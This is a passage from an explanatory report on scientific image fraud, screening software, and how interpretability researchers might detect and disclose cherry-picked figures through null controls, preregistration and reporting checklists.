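Outsiders started both cases, years after the papers had passed peer review. No major outlet published doubts about the amyloid images for sixteen years. David's complaint about Dana-Farber combined evidence from many papers that journals had usually considered one at a time. Reich called the usual approach "whack-a-mole", since dealing with single articles can hide a pattern across a laboratory. An interpretability researcher who compared figures across a team's papers might similarly notice that the same few features appear every time.

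Both critics had financial interests. David published his criticism before he filed the suit that could earn him a share of any settlement. The lawyer who first hired Schrag paid him $18,000 to examine the unrelated drug. The lawyer's clients were two neuroscientists who would profit if the share price of the drug's developer fell. These interests are good reasons to check the critics' work but not to dismiss it, because anyone could compare the published images, and in both cases the institute or the senior author eventually acknowledged that some were wrong.

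Institutions that respond to concerns about papers have interests too, and these are harder for outsiders to check. Dana-Farber had to respond to questions about papers by its own leaders. *Science* reported that NIH awarded Lesné a new grant in May 2022, four months after Schrag had sent the agency his concerns, and that the NIH officer responsible for the grant was a co-author of the 2006 paper. This doesn't establish that the connection influenced the award, but it illustrates why someone without ties to the authors should handle such concerns. A company that reviews its own interpretability claims faces a similar conflict.

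Delay also makes the evidence harder to find. NIH generally requires institutions to keep grant records for only three years after the final financial report, so a laboratory can discard original blots long before anyone questions them. The revised HHS rule normally covers only misconduct from the six years before an allegation. It makes exceptions for risks to public health and for researchers who have since cited or reused the disputed work for their own benefit. Under that rule, missing records are not in themselves evidence of misconduct, but they can be if the researcher destroyed them after learning of the allegation, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over.

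This protects people who have honestly lost old files, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to trust a figure. A reader commented on the Retraction Watch article that journals had repeatedly closed questions about papers by the Dana-Farber researchers because the authors could no longer find the originals. If journals do this, papers are easier to correct when their authors keep records than when they lose them. The Journal of Cell Biology's rule on missing originals avoids this problem for papers it has not yet published.

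Even a complete set of files may soon be less convincing. Leonid Schneider, who runs For Better Science, warns in *How AI will end science fraud* (2026) that AI tools can now generate plausible research data, including raw data. A biologist's stored image would need independent evidence of when and how the laboratory made it. In interpretability, researchers could expose invented numbers by recomputing the activations, but outsiders can't do that for a closed model such as Claude.

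## Image-screening software and the limits of detection

Bik checked 20,621 papers by eye, but nobody can remember enough images to notice every time a blot in one paper has already appeared in another. Journals now buy software that compares images across papers, and the best-known products are Proofig and Imagetwin. They are good at finding copied images but of little use for detecting when an author has picked a genuine result from many, which is the usual worry with interpretability figures.

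### How a program finds a copied image

Both products are commercial, so published research systems are a better guide to how such software works. The software in *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature* turns each page of a PDF into an image and cuts out the individual panels. One routine then searches for pieces of a gel that recur in the same panel or in others, and another searches for whole panels that recur in the same paper or elsewhere.

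Comparing the pixels directly would fail as soon as someone rotated or resized a copy. Many programs instead pick out distinctive points, such as the corner of a band or a speck of dust, and describe the area around each with a list of numbers. Ehret (2019), in *Robust copy-move forgery detection by false alarms control*, uses a common method called SIFT. It records how the brightness changes around a point, relative to the point's own scale and main direction. The numbers therefore stay nearly the same if someone turns, enlarges or brightens the picture. If u and v are the lists for two points, the distance between them is

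d = √Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)²

and a very small d suggests a match. Mirroring does change the lists, so a program also has to compare flipped versions. It can then check whether the matches fit together, because a single rotation, change of scale and shift should carry every point in the original to its place in the copy.

Genuine images also contain similar objects, and two honest bands on a blot can look very much alike. Ehret deals with this by estimating how many matches would occur by chance:

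expected false alarms = number of comparisons × probability of a chance match

An image with 1,000 points has 499,500 pairs, so a one-in-a-million coincidence would turn up about once in every two images. The program accepts a match only if the expected number of false alarms is below a set limit. For the same reason, four clean features are unimpressive when an author has looked through 200.

A search of the published literature involves far more comparisons, so it needs a stricter limit. Retraction Watch's *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction* puts Imagetwin's database at more than 160 million published items, about twice as many as the images Aquarius and colleagues had available in 2024. Searches on this scale can find matches that people miss. *SILA*, a paper on a similar research system, describes a retraction notice that linked one figure to seven others. The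 system found all seven and ten more that appeared to share content, including one that matched only after mirroring.

### Who uses the software and how it compares with people

In November 2026 Proofig became available inside ScholarOne, a system for submitting papers to journals. According to Hansen (2026), in *Proofig AI Joins the Silverchair Universe*, Proofig can automatically check every submission, comparing its images with one another and with more than 180 million published ones. Journal staff can then open a report on anything it flags. Proofig's chief executive says thousands of journals rely on ScholarOne, but Hansen doesn't say how many will switch the screening on.

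The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) routinely uses Imagetwin. Bik uses both products, but said in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* that they are "not perfect" and that she and others still scan papers by eye. Some authors check their own work before submitting it. Li Yuan (2026), in *彭科：用好学术诚信检测工具，把风险挡在投稿前*, reports on a talk about a Chinese platform that marks full, partial and rescaled duplicates in different colours. The speaker, from the institute behind the platform, warned against using such a tool to reach a final verdict of misconduct.

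Sholto David, whose complaint led to the Dana-Farber settlement, compared screening by eye with the Imagetwin software in *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*. He searched 715 papers with relevant images by eye, then again with the software. He found inappropriate duplications in 115 papers, 41 of which he had missed the first time. He had therefore caught about 64% of the total by eye, but the software missed some too. Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper* (2023), which republished part of a *Nature* news story, reports that Imagetwin found almost all of the papers David had identified by eye, at two to three times his speed.

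The comparison probably favours the software somewhat, because David judged the images at both stages and the second pass gave him another look at every paper. Reviewers of the preprint recommended at least one more judge and asked for examples of false alarms. The total omits duplications that both David and the software missed.

Aquarius and colleagues also found some problems only by eye. They add that the result of a scan can depend on the file. Software may find nothing in a whole PDF but detect a duplicate in one high-resolution figure from the same paper, or the reverse. They consider combining software with human inspection the most effective approach at present.

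*ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes a year of image screening at 15 journals, starting in March 2023. When Imagetwin flagged an image, a specialist inspected it and subtracted one suspected duplicate from the other in Photoshop. Identical pixels subtract to zero, so a true duplicate produces a completely black image. Only concerns that remained after all three steps went to the ethics staff, who contacted the authors.

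Of 2,627 accepted manuscripts, 410 had image problems: duplications in 248, unmarked splices in 125 and uneven enhancement in 37. The society's staff had other tools for splices and enhancement. Authors could usually fix the figure or the text, but the journals revoked six acceptances. Resolving a problem took staff an average of 1.5 hours before publication and up to ten hours afterwards.

The society reports a duplication rate of 3.9%, close to the 3.8% that Bik and colleagues found, and concludes that the rate has not risen. But it divides the 248 manuscripts with duplicated images by all 6,416 that the journals accepted, not by the 2,627 they screened. Among screened manuscripts, the rate was 9.4%. That is the fairer comparison, because every paper in Bik's survey mentioned western blots and so was likely to contain images. The society also counted images reused from earlier papers, which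 Bik's team did not. These figures therefore can't show whether duplication has become more common.

### Why many flagged papers have no problem

None of these comparisons gives a reliable detection or false-alarm rate, but assumed rates are enough to show why a person has to check the flags. Suppose a journal screens 10,000 papers, 3.8% of which have an image problem. The software flags 90% of the papers with a problem and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

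| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image problem | 342 | 38 | 380 |
| No image problem | 481 | 9,139 | 9,620 |
| Total | 823 | 9,177 | 10,000 |

Only 342 of the 823 flagged papers, or about 42%, have a real problem. The general formula, which Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, applies to AI-generated images, is

share of flags that are correct = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

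where s is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of papers with a problem. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, 78% of the flags would be correct. If it stayed at 5% but 16% of the papers had a problem, as in *Toxicology Reports*, the share would be 77%. The same software can therefore be mostly right at one journal and mostly wrong at another.

Human checking helps a lot. If staff dismissed nine in ten of the false alarms and none of the real problems, 88% of the remaining flags would be correct. Staff would still miss the 38 papers that the software never flagged. A correct flag also isn't a finding of misconduct. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025), which used a tool called FigCheck, treats its results only as indicators of possible duplication.

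### AI-generated images

A program that looks for copies can't match a new image generated by a model to an earlier one. Detecting such images requires software that recognises traces of the generation process, and people do not seem to be a good substitute. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 researchers with PhDs 104 pictures of western blots and animal tumours, half of which an AI model had altered to make them appear to support a different result.

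The researchers were right 50.5% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. On average, they called 38.5% of the altered images fake, and the same share of the genuine ones. The best of three commercial detectors had an AUC of 0.79, meaning that it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image 79% of the time. The worst scored 0.485, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

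All three detectors were designed mainly for general images, and Luo and colleagues did not test Proofig or Imagetwin. The study is good evidence that a determined forger could fool reviewers with these two kinds of image. It doesn't show how often an attempt would succeed, because it included only forgeries that had turned out well.

Gosselin tested three free detectors on 48 AI-generated blots from May 2024 and 48 genuine ones from 2015. The most sensitive detector caught 96% of the fakes but also flagged 46% of the genuine blots. If one blot in ten were fake, only 19% of the blots it flagged would be fake, and if one in 200 were fake, only 1% would be. Cropping each picture from four lanes to two reduced the detector's false alarms but also cut the share of fakes it caught from 96% to 58%, so a journal's result for a blot could depend on how the picture was cropped.

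Proofig AI claims much better results for its detector of AI-generated microscopy images, with 98% detection and 0.02% false positives. If those rates held in practice and 1% of images were AI-generated, 98% of the images it flagged would be AI-generated, compared with 2% for Gosselin's most sensitive detector. But these are the vendor's figures, and they depend on which images the company tested. If the false-positive rate applies to each image, a paper with 50 genuine images would have a 1% chance of at least one false alarm. The microbiology society, an Imagetwin customer, wrote in 2025 that tools for detecting AI-generated images were still not consistently reliable.

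Test sets can also make a detector look more accurate than it would be at a journal. *AEGIS* (2026), a benchmark of academic images in seven categories, contains 8,210 forgeries and 1,795 real images. A program that called every image fake would be right 82% of the time on this set and nearly always wrong at an ordinary journal. The benchmark is still useful for comparing detectors on different kinds of forgery, but overall accuracy on it is a poor guide to how far an editor should trust a flag.

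Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require original, uncropped images at submission and check the files' metadata, such as when the picture was taken. Reviewers would then look for biologically implausible results instead of visual flaws. These measures depend more on authors showing where an image came from than on spotting fakes.

### What the software would find in an interpretability paper

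Researchers generate most figures in interpretability papers with code, including the charts, heat maps and circuit diagrams. During the microbiology society's trial, Imagetwin could not find problems in line art, sketches or graphs. It has since improved, and Aquarius and colleagues report that it became able to assess one kind of scatter plot during their study. But better coverage would not help with the hypothetical deadline figure, because every shaded word in it reflects a real activation. The image would look the same whether the team had hand-picked feature 4,112 from 16,000 or drawn it at random.

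Searching for reused panels would still be worthwhile, because if the same heat map appears under two captions that name different seeds, at least one caption is probably wrong. But it would also raise false alarms that are rare in biology. Many papers on image networks print photographs from the same public datasets, so a match with an earlier paper is often innocent. Two almost identical saliency maps, one from a trained network and one from a random one, could be a copying mistake or, as in Adebayo's test, the paper's main result. Telling which would require the underlying numbers.

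Authors can also reuse a result without copying any pixels. *SciFigPlag-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tracing figures to their sources, includes redrawn diagrams and data replotted in another form. In interpretability, a circuit diagram redrawn from an earlier paper could pass for independent confirmation of that paper's result. To detect the reuse, a program would have to compare the components and connections in the two diagrams, since their layout and colours might be completely different.

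If a team releases the data behind its figures, anyone can redraw them and look for differences. This would expose a word shaded even though the feature was inactive on it, an undisclosed cut-off, or a bar whose height doesn't match the table. Some errors are also easier to catch in exact numbers than in a photograph. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds should not give activations that match to six decimal places. If they do, someone has probably loaded the same file twice. Repeated text is weaker evidence of an error, because the same text can be a genuine top activation for many neurons, as one Quora question was for 56 neurons in BERT. Evaluators that run a paper's code can also check whether the released numbers are correct.

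A cherry-picked figure would pass all of these checks, because its data are real and the plot represents them accurately.

### When an auditor can detect selection

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, by James Hinns and four colleagues, provides the best evidence on whether an outsider could detect cherry-picking. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for a model to give another answer.

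In their example, Bob uses a model to decide on loans, and it rejects Alice. Bob tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have been accepted if she had identified as male. Bob has said he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. The explanation about gender changes one feature and the one he gave changes two, so by his own rule he should have told Alice about gender.

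Hinns and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let F be the set of models under consideration, M the set of methods for generating explanations, and u(x, e) the score that the stated criterion gives to explanation e for person x. The candidates are

E(x) = { m(f, x) : f ∈ F, m ∈ M }

where m(f, x) is the explanation that method m produces for model f, and each random seed counts as a separate method. After ranking the candidates by u, with a fixed rule for ties, an explanation is cherry-picked if

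rank(e) > 1

The definition does not depend on anyone's motives. It does depend on the criterion that really governed the choice, and an auditor sees only the one the provider states. Another of their examples has a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Two of the five changes that would get her the loan are:

| Change | Features changed | Distance from her current situation |
|---|---|---|
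| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The distance is measured after scaling all features to between 0 and 1. Ranking by number of changes puts the explanation that mentions gender first, while ranking by distance favours the one that leaves it out. Both criteria are common and easy to defend. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender can look at all five explanations and then say that it chooses the one with the smallest distance. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance.

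One study tested what an auditor could detect at three levels of access, using the standard Adult dataset and the DiCE family of explanation programs. The simulated provider secretly avoided any explanation that involved sex, marital status or family relationship.

With full access, the auditor had the code, data, model, seeds and stated criterion. When the provider falsely claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could catch the deception because some explanations were not the closest the provider could have given. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes, its first ten explanations all fitted the claim, but eight of the first 100 did not. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten explanations at random would miss the deception 43% of the time, and would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of catching it.

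An auditor with partial access lacked something, such as the seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could use every feature and the other could not use the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones. DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, so a narrower search sometimes finds a simpler one. Switching to another version of DiCE changed the scores more than changing the seed did. An auditor who sees a slightly poor score therefore can't tell whether it comes from cherry-picking or from an ordinary choice of settings.

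Detection was infeasible in almost every realistic case when the auditor had only the explanations. An exception is when the auditor knows that the model is simple. For example, the explanations might imply that a lender accepts applicants of one gender only above €50,000 and the other only below it. No linear model can follow that rule, so a lender that claims to use a linear model has misreported something.

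One better candidate under the true criterion is enough to prove that an explanation is cherry-picked, but proving that it isn't requires ruling out every other candidate, including any from runs the provider never mentioned. Hinns and colleagues conclude that setting rules in advance offers more protection than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. They recommend fixing the seeds beforehand or averaging over several, stating how much computation the search may use, and agreeing on standard criteria within an industry such as banking.

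### How far the result applies to other explanations

The percentages come from one dataset and one family of methods, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages for neurons or circuits. But the reasoning applies whenever several results are defensible and an outsider sees only the procedure the author chose to report. The paper points out that simple stand-in models can approximate a complex model about equally well and still differ in how fair they appear, so a provider can publish the fairest-looking one. Mahale's 15,840 analyses of a single task suggest that researchers who draw circuit diagrams have at least as much choice.

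The definition itself is harder to apply to interpretability figures. Giving a loan applicant the top-ranked explanation is honest. But an interpretability team that ranks its features by how clean they look and prints the top four gives readers a flattering picture of the rest, even though it has followed its criterion exactly. A figure meant to show typical features needs a different rule, such as a random draw.

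Interpretability has one advantage in detecting cherry-picking, because an autoencoder has a fixed number of features, whereas a loan decision may have too many possible explanations to list. An auditor with the released model can therefore see where the published features rank among all of them, but not whether the team held back other runs.

A team can also cherry-pick a random draw if it can repeat the draw. Suppose a quarter of the features look clean. The chance that four random ones all do is 1 in 256, but a team that tried 200 seeds would have a 54% chance of finding at least one such draw. Its caption could truthfully say "four features drawn at random with seed 173", and anyone who reran the code with that seed would get the same four features. The caption is good evidence only if the team had to commit to the seed before it saw the features.

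## Proposed reporting standards for interpretability figures

An outsider can rarely prove that an author picked a figure from many candidates, but the author can easily report how many there were. Several groups have proposed what interpretability papers should disclose. Psychologists, microscopists and machine-learning conferences already have similar rules, and their experience helps show which proposals are likely to work.

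### Guidelines that researchers can revise

Lan and colleagues pair common faults in interpretability studies with checks that an auditor could make. Four of them bear directly on figures.

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The paper shows only favourable tasks or hand-picked examples | Test the method on random or complete sets of data, and report the failures |
| The paper has no sanity check | Run the method on a random network or scrambled labels, and confirm that the result gets worse |
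| A causal claim rests only on correlations | Disable or replace the components and measure what changes |
| The features come from one autoencoder run | Check whether they recur in other runs |

The first check would require the invented deadline figure to include some passages where feature 4,112 was active but no deadline appeared. It sets no number of failures to print and no method for picking them, so researchers could still choose mild ones.

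Lan and colleagues also work through an invented audit of a causal claim. The claim is that certain components help a model recognise heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The auditors find that the prompts are sensible and the main plots reproducible, but the only measure of success was the probability of the answer "urgent". When they compare the model's raw score for "urgent" with its score for "non urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

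For example, suppose the raw scores are 2 for "urgent", 1 for "non urgent" and 3 for an irrelevant word. The probability of "urgent" is then 24%. If a change to one component lowers the irrelevant word's score to 1, the probability of "urgent" rises to 58%, even though the gap between the scores for "urgent" and "non urgent" is still 1.

These checks are meant as a starting point. The main proposal is a website where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms, and debate draft guidelines with the evidence attached. Much of this material is now scattered across forum comments, social media and private messages.

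One objection is that the field is too young for standards, and that they could discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should cover only minimal requirements, and that researchers should remove any that turn out to be arbitrary. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they don't want anyone to rely on the system until researchers have tested it in practice.

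### The dead salmon and the randomised BERT

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to track the photographs. The error came from testing many places at once. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. With 2,000 voxels and a p-value threshold of 0.05, researchers should expect about 100 voxels to pass by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000025.

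*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and three colleagues, argues that interpretability has the same problem and a harder one. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations for each sentence. They then searched every layer for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Without a correction for multiple tests, some passed the 0.05 threshold. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict sentiment from the activations. It did better than chance, even though the network was untrained.

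Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but not the probe's success. Even a random network passes along information about which words a review contains, and the probe can learn from those words by itself. Comparing the probe's accuracy with guessing therefore reveals little about what BERT learned in training.

The paper proposes comparing the trained network with random versions of the same network instead. If B is the number of random versions and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

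p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The researchers applied this to BERT, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of the network. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random versions.

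The test can also support a claim. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. Probes on the model's input embeddings of the place names explained about 45% of the variation, and this fell to 38% after the embeddings passed through layers with random weights. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than those on the random layers, which is good evidence that training added something.

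According to the paper, some of these controls, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at random, take little computation. For a single test, 20 random versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, but a team that tested twelve layers and used the Bonferroni correction would need at least 239. Random-weight controls for sparse autoencoders take much more computation because they require training a new autoencoder on each random network.

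A control must also repeat the search that produced the figure. If a team read 300 features and printed the best, it should compare that feature with the best of 300 from each random network. Almost any hand-picked feature would look impressive next to an average one.

Some circuit researchers already use null controls. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. But their circuits for the same task often differed, so passing a null control doesn't show that a circuit is the only explanation.

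### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group as "fragility". The last column gives an example of each problem using the deadline figure.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, dataset or settings, or the authors ran many tests without correcting for them | The feature disappears when the team retrains the autoencoder |
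| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | The model spreads information about deadlines over many features, so no single one tracks them |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Legal deadline" and "length of time" both fit every passage from the court filings |
| Mismatch with the claim | The authors measured something other than what they claim | The feature is active on deadlines, but the caption says the model uses it to reason about them |

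Ordinary statistical practice can deal with estimation error, and null controls expose many mismatches. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny network. The network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a researcher disables either part by setting it to 0, the other still produces the right output every time. A diagram with only A and a diagram with only B therefore both get a perfect score. Choosing the simpler diagram doesn't help, because each has one part.

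If the researcher instead sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output changes to 1, which the diagram with only B cannot explain. Only the diagram with both parts predicts the result of every such experiment. In a large network, though, researchers may not know which experiments would distinguish between the candidate diagrams. The paper recommends that they then report all the explanations that fit, not just one.

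It also asks authors to declare their task, meaning the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured errors. The total error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. Authors don't have to print this formula, but they should be able to say what each part of it is. They could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation. The paper accepts this as long as they report the choice, because readers can then treat it as an assumption.

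Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar rule for causal claims. Authors would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. For a circuit, one assumption might be that disabling a component doesn't activate a backup elsewhere in the network.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a dedicated section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They reported the same absence in a larger set of 30. The second result is weak because two people coded those papers from their titles and abstracts, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. The coders also agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging how far each disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu attribute this to papers stating their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear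 coding rule would produce the same disagreement.

### Registering a test in advance

Preregistration would record researchers' choices before they see the results. Vaccaro offers a template for experiments on the behaviour of AI agents. Researchers would register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rules for discarding responses, and the planned analysis. If they plan to check a result on several models, they would have to name them all in advance and report them all afterwards. Otherwise a team could test six models, report only the three that worked, and present them as evidence that the result is robust.

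Researchers can cheat by exploring freely and then registering only the version that worked. On Vaccaro's template, they therefore report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying fifteen prompts is fine, but readers need to know, because the registered prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected result. A dishonest researcher could still lie about this, but the lie would be in a dated public record.

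Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubted that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration necessary, because nothing else limits how many versions a researcher tries. Releasing the code is not a substitute, because the code usually reproduces only the final version.

Vaccaro's proposal doesn't cover research on the inside of networks, where preregistration is harder to enforce. An interpretability researcher with a copy of the model can run the whole experiment privately and register it the next day, whereas a psychologist who registers a study before recruiting anyone can't already know the results. Testing on passages that someone else selects after registration would give some protection.

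Preregistration is also a poor fit for discovery, since nobody can register a prediction about a feature they haven't found. Vaccaro proposes labeling exploratory work as exploratory and registering a separate test of any findings. In the deadline example, the team could search however it liked until it found feature 4,112. It could then register a prediction that the feature will be active on at least 80% of the deadlines in a fresh set of contracts and on at most 10% of the cooking times in a set of recipes. This takes one extra experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. The exemption is reasonable only if authors don't later cite an exploratory figure as an established result.

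Some researchers want to adapt their tests as results come in, but ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if they keep checking the results and stop when they look favorable, as Simmons and colleagues showed for p-values. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) builds on confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. Each trial samples an input and an intervention and scores how well the explanation predicted the outcome, and the interval gives a range for the average score. This would let a team search for counterexamples without fixing the sample size beforehand, but by itself it wouldn't reveal that the team had tested ten circuits and reported only one.

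### What existing checklists require

NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist, which includes rules on error bars. In the blog post *standard error of what now*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) objected that authors had to disclose when their error bars assume a normal distribution but did not have to release their code. The conference asked only for "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". Recht called the checklist a charade and argued that the field's big ideas had come from intuition rather than careful statistics.

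Recht's argument is stronger for new methods than for interpretability figures. If a new training method works, other people will find out by using it, even if the original paper lacked good error bars. Using a model does not expose a wrong feature label, because the model works equally well whatever a researcher calls its parts. Still, Recht is right that a rule can be strict about a detail and lax about something more important. The error-bar rule would not apply to the deadline figure, since highlighted passages have no error bars. Even in a bar chart, error bars cover only the runs that the researchers included.

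The language processing conference NAACL came closer to the problem in its older *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021). It asked researchers to report the exact number of runs and the criterion for selecting among them. An interpretability team could likewise report how many features it examined and how it chose which ones to show.

Conferences can also make it easier to publish results that authors would otherwise leave out. NeurIPS (2026) has a category for negative results, but it requires a surprising finding on an important question and states that a failed experiment alone is not enough. A retrained autoencoder without a deadline feature would almost certainly not qualify, so it should be reported in a line in the original paper. NeurIPS is also trying out an official track for reproducibility studies in 2026.

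Microscopists have written the most detailed rules for images. *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses* (Schmied, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) sorts its requirements into three levels: minimal, recommended and ideal. The minimal level is non-negotiable, while the ideal level includes practices many laboratories can't yet manage, such as putting every image in a specialised public database. This is a sensible way to address the complaint that standards are too demanding, because a small team can meet the first level without claiming to meet the third.

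Several rules in the checklist by Schmied and colleagues would suit heat maps and highlighted text. A figure that enlarges part of an image should mark where that part lies in the whole. If the brightness scale is nonlinear, the checklist also suggests including a linear version for comparison. The original files should be available, and Schmied and colleagues strongly discourage offering them only "upon request" because such requests often fail.

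The checklists and the QUAREP-LiMi guidance on image format, which come from the same initiative, both warn against cherry-picking, but neither calls for reporting how many images the authors looked through. The checklists also deliberately leave image manipulation to other guidance.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI companies should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The list includes the number of runs, the uncertainty, and whether the company registered in advance what result would prove its conclusion wrong. When details are too dangerous to publish, the company would show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report. A company that keeps its model private could do the same for an interpretability figure, with an outsider confirming the number of features examined.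 McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a bad test can still meet the standard in full.

### A worked disclosure for the deadline figure

The table below illustrates a minimum disclosure of seven items for the invented figure of feature 4,112. All the numbers are made up. Each item has support in at least one of the proposals, but no proposal contains this exact set.

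| Item | What the team writes | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | "We read 300 of the 16,000 features, numbers 3,813 to 4,112. We judged 24 of them clear." | Vaccaro, on disclosing earlier attempts |
| Selection rule | "From the 24, we chose the one that was easiest to explain. The four passages are the ones that best fit the label among the 20 strongest." | NAACL, on the criterion for selecting runs |
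| Random sample | "Beside them we print four passages drawn at random from all those where the feature is active. In a larger random sample, 7 of 20 mention a deadline. Of 20 random features, 2 were clear." | Lan and colleagues, on random data and failures |
| Cropping | "We cut each passage to twelve words and left activations below 4 unshaded. The maximum is 8. The full passages are in the supplement." | Schmied and colleagues, on enlarged details and colour scales |
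| All runs | "We trained one autoencoder each on layers 3 and 10, and ten on layer 7. A matching feature appeared in 6 of the other 9 runs on layer 7." | Vaccaro, on reporting every planned version; Lan and colleagues, on repeated autoencoder runs |
| Null control | "We repeated the search on 20 networks with random weights, using automated scores. In 2 of them, the best of 300 features scored at least as high as ours." | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
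| Source data | "The activations, prompts, seeds, code and all twelve autoencoders are available for download." | Schmied and colleagues, on original files; Vaccaro, on raw outputs and code |

The four highlighted passages haven't changed, but a reader would now draw different conclusions from them. Only 8% of the features the team read were clear, so feature 4,112 is not representative. The random sample supports this, although 2 out of 20 is compatible with a true share from about 1% to 32%. Most of feature 4,112's activations are unrelated to deadlines, so "legal deadlines" describes at most its strongest activations. The feature recurs in two-thirds of the other runs, which is reassuring.

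The null control gives a p-value of (1 + 2)/(20 + 1), or 0.14. A network that had learned nothing could easily have produced a feature this clean, perhaps because the feature responds to a single word such as "days". The team could still publish the figure as an example of what a feature looks like, but it would need better evidence, such as the registered test on contracts and recipes, to claim that the model has learned a concept of deadlines.

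The seven items differ greatly in how much work they take. The first two and the cropping note take a few minutes if the team kept a log, but are nearly impossible to reconstruct without one. The random samples might take an afternoon. The extra seeds and the null control need far more compute, because together they require training 29 more autoencoders than a single run on layer 7 would. A small team could reasonably leave those two out, say so, and make a weaker claim. That would fit the tiered approach of the microscopy checklists, with the log and the random samples as the minimum.

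Even complete disclosure can't guarantee a sound result. Disclosure would not have caught the misleading measure in the heart-attack example unless someone knew to question it. It also depends on honest answers, although released data would let others check some of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also proposes grading explanations on several qualities, including whether they hold up across seeds and paraphrased prompts. Some checks can be automated. The tool in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), for example, evaluates a study's code as well as its text.

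### Adoption and evidence that the rules work

The NeurIPS checklist has the clearest enforcement of the rules that apply to interpretability papers. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their website has no users yet. Null controls are spreading without a formal standard, as the work of Heap, Korznikov and Makou shows. Preregistration is still unusual in the field, though Mahale preregistered the study of 15,840 circuit analyses. Publication in *Nature Methods* gives the microscopy checklists some authority but doesn't show how many laboratories follow them.

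None of the interpretability proposals includes a test of whether it makes published figures more representative. The dead salmon experiments are good evidence that null controls can change a conclusion, but not that a reporting rule would lead authors to use those controls properly.

Preregistration has the most evidence behind it, all from other sciences. Medical researchers have used a public registry of clinical trials since 2000, and it now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists adopted preregistration later, as they realised that many published findings were unreliable. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 replication project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The replications also found effects about half as large. Preregistered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more null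 results than other studies.

We would expect this if preregistration reduces selective reporting, but it is not proof. Researchers usually choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be more careful anyway or study riskier hypotheses. A conference could get better evidence by randomly choosing half of its interpretability submissions and requiring them to include the number of items examined and a random sample of those items. Independent researchers could then draw their own samples from the released models and compare how well the figures in each half represent those samples.

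The history of biomedical image rules suggests that enforcement matters too. The Journal of Cell Biology, which checked whether authors followed its rules, had the lowest rate of duplicated images in Bik's survey, though its screening may not be the only reason.

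## Auditing interpretability papers by rerunning them

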